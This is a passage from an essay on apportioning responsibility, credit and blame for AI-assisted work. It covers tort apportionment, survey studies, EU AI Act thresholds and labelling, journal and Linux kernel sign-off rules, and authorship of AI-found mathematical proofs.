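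Ferey and Dehez offer the Shapley value as a benchmark for dividing damages after one wrongdoer has paid the victim in full. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), they add weights to match the American Restatement of Torts, which divides harm first by causation and then by responsibility. If a court gave the firm three times the laboratory's weight in Helena's case, the firm would pay €150,000 and the laboratory €50,000. But the weights come from the court's view of who behaved worse, so the calculation can't replace that judgement.

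Better theories of causation may not help. In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Bernstein concludes that the leading theories can't capture the causal differences that matter when people judge each other morally.

### Little credit, full blame

A person's share can also count differently depending on whether the result is good or bad. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023) that people deserve credit only if they put in some effort, show talent or make a sacrifice, whereas recklessness or negligence is enough for blame. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay deserves little credit for its good points but may still be responsible for its false claims.

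Several of the same researchers then tested whether the public agrees. For *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues surveyed 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore in 2023, after preregistering their hypotheses. Each participant read about Robin, who published a blog post after skimming it. Robin had either written the post by hand, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with a model fine-tuned on Robin's own earlier writing. The post turned out to be either very useful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

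| Difference from writing by hand, in points | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, standard model | −18.5 | −24.7 | −11.8 |
| Credit, personalised model | −4.2 (not significant) | −7.2 (not significant) | −6.7 (not significant) |
| Blame, standard model | +11.4 | +5.5 (not significant) | −3.1 (not significant) |

Using a standard model cost Robin credit in all three countries and did not significantly reduce blame in any of them. (A programming error spoiled the handwriting group in Singapore, but participants there also gave more credit for the personalised model than for the standard one.)

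Robin was careless in every version of the story, so the results don't show how people would judge someone who checked the post properly. Earp and colleagues also caution against comparing the credit and blame ratings directly, because they used different scales. The change in each rating when AI was involved is better evidence.

The result for the personalised model is a problem for a compute threshold, because fine-tuning on one person's writing takes almost no compute, yet it restored most of the lost credit in Britain and America. Participants seem to have cared where the material came from. *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty*, a 2025 follow-up with 774 British participants, found that personalisation also raised credit and perceived authorship for paintings.

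In *The AI Penalization Effect*, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025) ran 11 experiments with 3,846 people and found that participants paid workers less for using AI because they thought those workers deserved less credit. In the first experiment, participants offered a graphic designer $33 on average for an advertisement if the designer had asked to use AI, and $47 if the story didn't mention AI. Salaried designers received average bonuses of $16 if they used AI, compared with $31 otherwise. The effect also appeared when real gig workers received real money.

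The credit a person loses doesn't all pass to the machine. He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, asked 155 knowledge workers how much authorship credit a writing partner deserved. Participants gave an AI partner less credit than a human colleague for the same contribution, and the credit also varied with the kind of contribution and who had taken the initiative. According to *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of image editing, earlier research had likewise found that people don't judge creative contributions by the amount of activity alone. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect "achievement gaps", where nobody can claim a useful piece of work as an achievement.

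*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants, about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loans, such as rejecting applicants unfairly. The story didn't show which member was at fault. Participants rated the human's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even if they had to imagine being the human themselves. They apparently gave the human more responsibility because they thought the AI had less freedom to act. The researchers didn't preregister these studies, and the smallest effect, 47.8 against 40.8, is modest.

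*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020) reports an experiment in which people assigned more responsibility to an AI system when the researchers described it as an agent than when they called it a tool. Marketing an AI product as an autonomous colleague may therefore affect whom the public blames when it fails.

The asymmetry makes sense if credit and blame attach to different things. Credit rewards a person's contribution, however small, but blame usually follows from breaking a duty, and a person can have the whole duty after doing very little of the work. The analyst wrote a fifth of the warehouse report, but if her job included checking the safety figures, she had to check all of them. One American in Earp and colleagues' survey wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

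In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) makes a similar point about reviewers of scientific papers. One reviewer checks a model's criticism, agrees with it and can defend it, while another submits the same criticism without understanding it. A record of who wrote the words would be the same for both.

Full blame is fair only if the person had a real chance to do better. Ye cites research on "moral crumple zones", where people hold the nearest human responsible even though that person had little control. If the consultancy gave the analyst ten minutes to approve the report, and the tool did not show where its figures came from, most of the blame should go to the people who arranged the work that way. Nyilasy and colleagues' results suggest that observers might still blame the analyst.

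### The problem of many hands

*Who Is Responsible* uses Shirley Jackson's story "The Lottery", in which a village of about 300 people stones one of its members to death, to illustrate the danger of dividing responsibility. If the villagers share the blame equally, each has 1/300 of it, far less than a murderer's guilt. Anyone planning a murder could then reduce their own guilt by recruiting more helpers.

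Chockler and Halpern's formula has the same problem. If 20 stones were enough to kill the victim and 300 villagers each threw one, a single throw would have been decisive only if 280 others had held back, so each thrower's degree of responsibility is 1/281. That may be a reasonable measure of how much one throw mattered, but it is a poor measure of guilt, because every villager meant to kill.

Two people can each be fully guilty of the same killing, so guilt doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. But the compensation Helena receives should add up to the €200,000 she lost, because she should not collect it twice. A rule that divides compensation may therefore be sensible even if dividing guilt would be absurd.

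A threshold can leave small contributors with no responsibility. If only parties with more than a third of the total are responsible, at most two can qualify, and none of four equal contributors would be responsible. The EU's one-third rule uses a different baseline but has the same weakness, since the three firms that each modify a model using 30% of the original's compute all fall below it. Responsibility is also harder to assign in AI supply chains than in the village, because the parties may have meant no harm and been only slightly careless, or not careless at all. For example, no one was obviously to blame when the hospital's planned software update delayed another system's alarms.

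The chance of escaping responsibility also affects how careful people are. *Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) examines this effect under several tests of causation. Suppose a laboratory and a modifier could each fix a defect for €10,000, and either defect alone would cause a €200,000 loss. If both are careless, each can say that the other's defect would have caused the loss anyway. If a court accepts this argument, neither company pays, so neither has a reason to spend €10,000 if it expects the other to be careless. If the court instead charges each of them half the loss, each pays €100,000, and fixing the defect is cheaper whatever the other company does.

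Exempting small contributors can again leave no one with a financial reason to fix a problem. If four companies contribute equally and the threshold is one-third, each would pay €50,000 under an equal split but nothing under the threshold, so none would spend €10,000 on a fix. The remedy is to make someone responsible for the shares below the threshold, whether the original developer, the firm that sells the finished product, or all the contributors jointly.

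### When a threshold is the better rule

Despite these problems, a threshold can be a good way to decide who must do paperwork and testing before anything goes wrong. The Commission chose compute because a firm can estimate it in advance, which it can't do for its Shapley share of an accident that hasn't happened. Regulators can also check a number from records without studying every product.

Small firms gain the most from a threshold. Suppose 1,000 firms fine-tune models, a full safety test costs €50,000, and a compute threshold exempts all but ten of them. The 990 exempt firms save €49.5 million in total. The exemption is worthwhile if testing would have prevented less than €50,000 of harm per exempt firm on average. If one small modification in 1,000 causes a €10 million loss that a test would have caught, the average is €10,000 and the exemption saves more than it costs. If one in 100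 does, the average is €100,000 and the exemption costs twice what it saves.

Nobody has good figures for these rates, but the arithmetic shows that a threshold is defensible only if its measure tracks danger well enough that small contributions are usually harmless. The insecure-code experiment showed that compute is a poor measure of the danger from changes in a model's behaviour, so a compute threshold is easier to defend for documentation duties than for safety duties.

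A threshold must also be hard to stay under on purpose, which favours rules that add up a firm's successive changes, as California's SB 53 does. Its errors must be tolerable for the people they affect. If the Copyright Office wrongly decides that an artist contributed too little, she loses a right and the public can copy her picture. An injured person is left to bear the loss if a court wrongly decides that every company contributed too little to the injury.

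Thresholds are least useful for liability after an accident. The court is examining one event, with witnesses and records, so it doesn't need a rough proxy to choose among thousands of firms. Firms' wish to know in advance whether they would be liable is still some reason to have thresholds, but insurance can meet part of that need.

### Duties for whoever can prevent the harm

The law could place a duty on whoever is best able to foresee or prevent the harm, instead of measuring contributions. As Ferey and Dehez explain, the economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that causation is irrelevant if accident law aims to maximise social welfare. The relevant question is then which arrangement of activities costs society least. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi later called the party that could avoid an accident at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider".

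The Viennese firm was probably best placed to prevent Helena's injury. It knew that its users would ask about medicines, and it could have connected the app to a list of dangerous drug combinations. The laboratory supplied 99% of the compute, but to prevent the injury it would have had to anticipate every product that anybody might build. Other parties are better placed to prevent other harms. If the original model could help someone make a poison, the laboratory could fix that once for everybody. If the clinic in Graz tells the app to stop referring patients to staff, the clinic can prevent the resulting harm by not giving that instruction.

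This test handles small contributions better than a threshold does. It can also assign duties to several parties for different risks, so nobody avoids responsibility merely because many others contributed. But it is harder to apply before an accident, when each company can say that another is better placed to act. If the law placed a duty only on the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, the others could take less care, even where a second check would be worth its cost.

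Companies can also exploit the idea by pointing to the user, who is always the last person able to catch a mistake. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* objects to OpenAI's short notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, arguing that it shifts checking onto users while the product keeps its confident tone. The article cites a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time. It accepts that some users have duties of their own, such as lawyers, whom courts have penalised for citing cases an AI invented. A lawyer can look up every case before filing a brief. Helena could have read the leaflet in the ibuprofen packet, but she had no way to know how often the app was wrong, which the firm could have found out in an afternoon.

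## Rules that name a responsible person whatever the share

Some rules require someone to accept responsibility for the whole output, no matter how much of it she made or whether another party could more easily have prevented a harm. One attraction is that a teacher or an editor can question whoever signed a text, even if the text doesn't show who made it.

### A mark or an editor

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, combines this approach with a threshold. The threshold decides when an output needs a mark that software can read. A provider whose system generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial, unless the system only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user put in. (Providers with systems already on the market in August had until 2 December.)

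The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which don't bind courts, make a provider's duty to mark content depend on whether the AI significantly changed the content's meaning, style or intent. A provider need not mark corrected grammar or a slightly brightened photograph. Nor must it mark a translation, even though the AI chooses every word and its share by word count would be 100%. It must mark a summary, or a photograph whose meaning changes because the AI removed someone.

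In the warehouse report, the software firm would have to mark the sections its tool drafted, but not the analyst's conclusion if the tool only corrected her spelling. The mark shows how the content was produced but doesn't identify its creator.

The duty to tell readers falls on the deployer. A business that publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public about a matter of public interest must label it, unless someone has reviewed the text and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore print an article written entirely by AI without a label if an editor has properly checked it, but it needs a label if AI rewrote a tenth of a reporter's article and nobody checked that tenth.

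The European Commission expects reviewers to have relevant knowledge and, at a minimum, to check the facts. A spell-check, a written editorial policy or a quick approval isn't enough, and neither is review by a second AI followed by a person who checks only the grammar. If AI changes the substance after an editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies. The publisher should also make it easy to identify and contact whoever holds editorial responsibility.

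The consultancy could send the warehouse report to a single client without a label, because the rule covers only published text. If it posted the report on its website, the passage on ammonia limits would probably count as a matter of public safety. The reviewer would then have to be able to recognise a wrong limit. The duty would fall on the consultancy as deployer, not on the analyst.

A reader who sees no label can't tell whether a person wrote the text, an editor checked an AI draft or the publisher broke the rule. The machine-readable mark may help, because a regulator who finds a mark but no label on an article about a public matter has a reason to ask for evidence of the review. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Publishers can also join the EU's code of practice, whose signatories commit to having review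 policies and a responsible person, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

A business that publishes a deep fake must disclose that it is one, even if an editor has carefully reviewed it. The duty is lighter for artistic and satirical works.

### Authors who answer for everything

Scientific journals settled on a similar rule in 2023, after several papers had listed ChatGPT as an author. According to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an advisory body for journals. COPE says AI tools can't be authors because they "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". It holds the human authors fully responsible for the manuscript, "even those parts produced by an AI tool", and requires them to disclose which tool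 they used and how.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors excludes chatbots as authors for the same reason. It also requires every author to have contributed substantially to the study's design or data, drafted or critically revised the paper, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

The first of these is a contribution threshold, and a model that designed an experiment could probably meet it, but the accountability condition excludes the model. Human authors have to meet every condition, so if a model designed the study, analysed the data and wrote the paper, and a researcher only approved the result, the paper may have no eligible author.

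The editors also expect each author to know which colleague is responsible for which part. In a paper by five people, the statistician can explain the statistics, but if a model did them, one of the five still has to be able to explain them.

*AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* (Bjerre, 2026) extends this idea beyond science. The Danish culture minister had told the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg that he had not written his own autobiography because he had used AI. Bjerre replies that an author is the person who can answer for a text. Thorborg would pass that test if he could defend the book, but the US copyright test would still depend on which of its expression came from him.

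### A signature on every patch

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, takes code from thousands of people. Since 2004, everyone who submits a patch (a proposed change to the code) has had to add a line reading "Signed-off-by" and their name. The line certifies that they have the right to contribute the code under the kernel's licence.

The Linux kernel's documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line to a patch. The human submitter must review all the generated code, check that it complies with the licence, sign off on it, and take full responsibility for the patch. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the tool and the model version.

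The tool's share of the work does affect what submitters must disclose. On a companion page, the project asks for disclosure if a tool created "a meaningful amount" of the contribution, which excludes corrected spelling and completed variable names. But a submitter who gets disclosure wrong is still responsible for the whole patch, so the vague wording matters less than it would in a rule about liability.

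Signing honestly for where the code came from is harder. A programmer who accepts a model's output doesn't know whether it repeats someone else's code, as she would if she had copied it herself. The GEMA case showed that models can reproduce training material almost exactly even when the prompt contains none of it.

### Who signs a theorem

Mathematicians have spent much of 2026 arguing about who should be named as an author of a proof. In April, 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use. In August, 25% did, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) put the share at about half by late November.

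The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) calls for credit to stay with people and states that responsibility for correct arguments and complete citations remains "exclusively with the human authors". Thousands of mathematicians have signed it, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it.

OpenAI's paper on the unit distance problem lists only "OpenAI" as author. Paul Erdős posed the problem in 1946, asking how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. When Computational Complexity named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck objected that the whole company had achieved the result.

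Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author, though not always. According to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on his personal website in November as work he had done with Claude. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, in *What does generative AI mean for science?*, describe an OpenAI manager who joined four physicists as co-author of a paper "on behalf of" ChatGPT.

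Suppose each of these papers contained an error.

| Who signs | Example | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|
| People only | The Leiden Declaration's rule | The named people, even for steps a model found |
| A person who worked with a model | The Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge |
| A company | The unit distance problem | OpenAI, but no particular mathematician |
| A model | Papers that list Claude | Nobody on the author line; in practice, Anthropic as publisher |

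If a computer has checked a proof, an error is unlikely to be a false step. Alpöge also published 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software verifies every step, so nobody has to read them all to trust the result. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, and that the paper cites earlier work and can be followed by a reader.

Other mathematicians have so far done much of the work of correcting OpenAI's write-ups. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026) describes an online repository, announced on Terence Tao's blog in October, where volunteers fix incomplete citations and unclear proofs in the write-ups.

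A company's signature has some value because a company like OpenAI can publish a correction, pay damages and meet the editorial-responsibility condition in Article 50. But the medical editors expect a group that signs collectively to identify the individuals who take responsibility. A reader puzzled by a lemma needs a person to write to, and the name "OpenAI" doesn't identify one.

Naming Claude may be the most accurate way to say who found the argument, and Claude can explain the argument on request. But Claude can't suffer for a mistake, and Anthropic may one day retire the version that wrote the paper.

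The mathematician Michael Harris, who helped draft the declaration, accepts that its position on authorship is a political choice and doesn't follow from what the word "author" means. He adds in *Quick clarification on authorship*, from his newsletter Silicon Reckoner, that some mathematicians refused to sign because they would credit an AI system for a valid proof in some circumstances. The two sides disagree about credit but could still agree on who answers for errors.

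The medical journal *BMJ* lists what each contributor did and names a guarantor who accepts responsibility for the whole paper. A mathematical paper could likewise report that Claude found the argument and name a mathematician who guarantees the statement, the citations and the exposition. The Leiden group would still object to crediting Claude, but the public already judges credit and blame by different standards, and there seems little reason for an author line to combine the two.

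In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) would lower the stakes of authorship by moving the profession away from an "ownership culture" of priority and publication records and relying more on talks, discussion and oral examination in hiring. If careers depended less on authorship, fewer people would fight over it, though someone would still have to correct errors in the papers.

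For now, AI companies can choose their own rule. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in November, within hours of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI posted proofs of a 1979 conjecture about the limits of efficient computation. Both put the papers on their own GitHub pages, where no journal's authorship policy applies.

### Signing without checking

A signature protects readers only if the person who signs has checked the work. In a well-known 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. All of them were qualified to reject the suggestions, and in ordinary practice they would have signed their ratings.

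Better AI may make this worse. In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), 181 recruiters assessed 44 CVs with the help of AI. Those with the better AI put in less effort and judged less accurately than those with a weaker one. Their lower effort is understandable. If one AI-drafted report in 50 contains a serious error and a proper check takes three hours, a reviewer spends 150 hours on average for each error she catches, while a colleague who signs reports unread is right 49 times out of 50.

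Errors also get through in signed work. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection tools, reported finding more than 100 invented citations in about 50 of the 4,841 papers it had scanned from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. That is about 1% of the papers, and the count includes only one kind of error, which anyone can catch by looking up the reference. The authors had accepted responsibility for their papers, and expert reviewers had read them.

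In a milder case involving the kernel, the developer Sasha Levin revealed in 2025 that a model had written all of a small patch already accepted under his name. He had reviewed and tested it, but it dropped a setting that helped performance, and the maintainer who accepted it didn't know that AI had written it, according to the Linux news site LWN. With a disclosure line, the maintainer would at least have known to look harder.

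In a more encouraging 2026 randomised trial cited by Bjerre, 70 clinicians used AI as a second opinion while keeping responsibility for the diagnosis, and their accuracy rose from 75% to 82%. But the average doesn't show how often they caught the AI's errors, and a signature is supposed to guarantee that the signer catches them.

As written, Article 50 is stricter than the journal and kernel rules because a careless review voids the exception, but it is hard to prove how careful a review was. A publisher could keep a record of which facts the reviewer checked and what she changed. A regulator should be suspicious of a reviewer who has changed nothing in 200 articles.

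### More than anyone can read

Even a conscientious signer has limited time. If the drafting tool lets the consultancy produce 40 reports a week, proper three-hour checks take 120 hours, and one reviewer working 37 hours can check only 12 reports. If one report in 50 contains a serious error, the 28 unchecked reports would let through slightly more than one such error every two weeks. The consultancy can hire more reviewers, publish less, label the unreviewed reports, or tell its one reviewer to work faster, which costs nothing until someone complains about a report.

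The people who receive the work have the same problem and less control over it. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026), written for a series on what happens when papers become easy to produce but remain hard to referee, calls for journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed disclosure of AI use. The Leiden Declaration asks authors to make reviewing easier by giving precise references and, where feasible, formal proofs.

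A large volume of work can be as hard to handle when it is correct as when it is bad. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, wrote in spring 2026 that they had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. Most were now correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

The kernel's policy lets maintainers reject AI-generated patches, ask for extra testing or put them at the back of the queue. This is probably the most useful part of the policy, because a rule about signatures doesn't limit how much one person may sign for. Journals could do something similar by capping the number of submissions per author.

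### People who never agreed

An editor or programmer who signs makes a promise, usually to a publisher, a journal or a project. People harmed by an error may not be party to that promise. The kernel is an extreme case, because its licence disclaims all warranties and, as far as the law allows, liability for damages. If a faulty patch crashes a hospital's server, the submitter's "full responsibility" means that other developers will expect a fix and may trust the submitter less, but it does not compensate the hospital.

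The warehouse worker is only slightly better off. If the consultancy published the wrong ammonia limit without a proper review or a label, he could complain to the regulator, but any fine would go to the state. He would probably have no product-liability claim, since the EU's Court of Justice held in the horseradish case that inaccurate advice didn't make a newspaper defective. His remaining option would be a negligence claim under national law, and a record of careful review under Article 50 would weaken it.

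He is therefore worse off if naming a responsible editor frees everyone else from responsibility. Article 50 doesn't free them. The software firm must still mark the tool's output, whatever the consultancy accepts, and a label doesn't affect whether the content is lawful. If the wrong limit came from the firm's outdated manual, a court could still consider a claim against the firm.

Naming a responsible person is also of little use if she can't pay damages. A freelancer who signs for AI-written safety manuals may have no insurance, and a company might choose her for that reason. Article 50 partly prevents this, because a company still counts as the deployer when it uses freelancers who work under its control. The journal rule has no such protection, so a junior researcher can be held responsible for the output of a model that her supervisor told her to use.

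People who write without AI may also lose readers' trust. Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PEERPEN*, interviewed 15 people who had tried an AI writing assistant for replies on mental-health forums. Whether participants felt that a reply was theirs depended not only on how much of it the AI had written, but also on whether they had supplied the intention behind it and made the final decision about what to send, which supports the idea behind signatures. But they expected that if such tools became common, readers would start to doubt replies written entirely by people, so a volunteer who has never used AI could sign every message and still not be believed.
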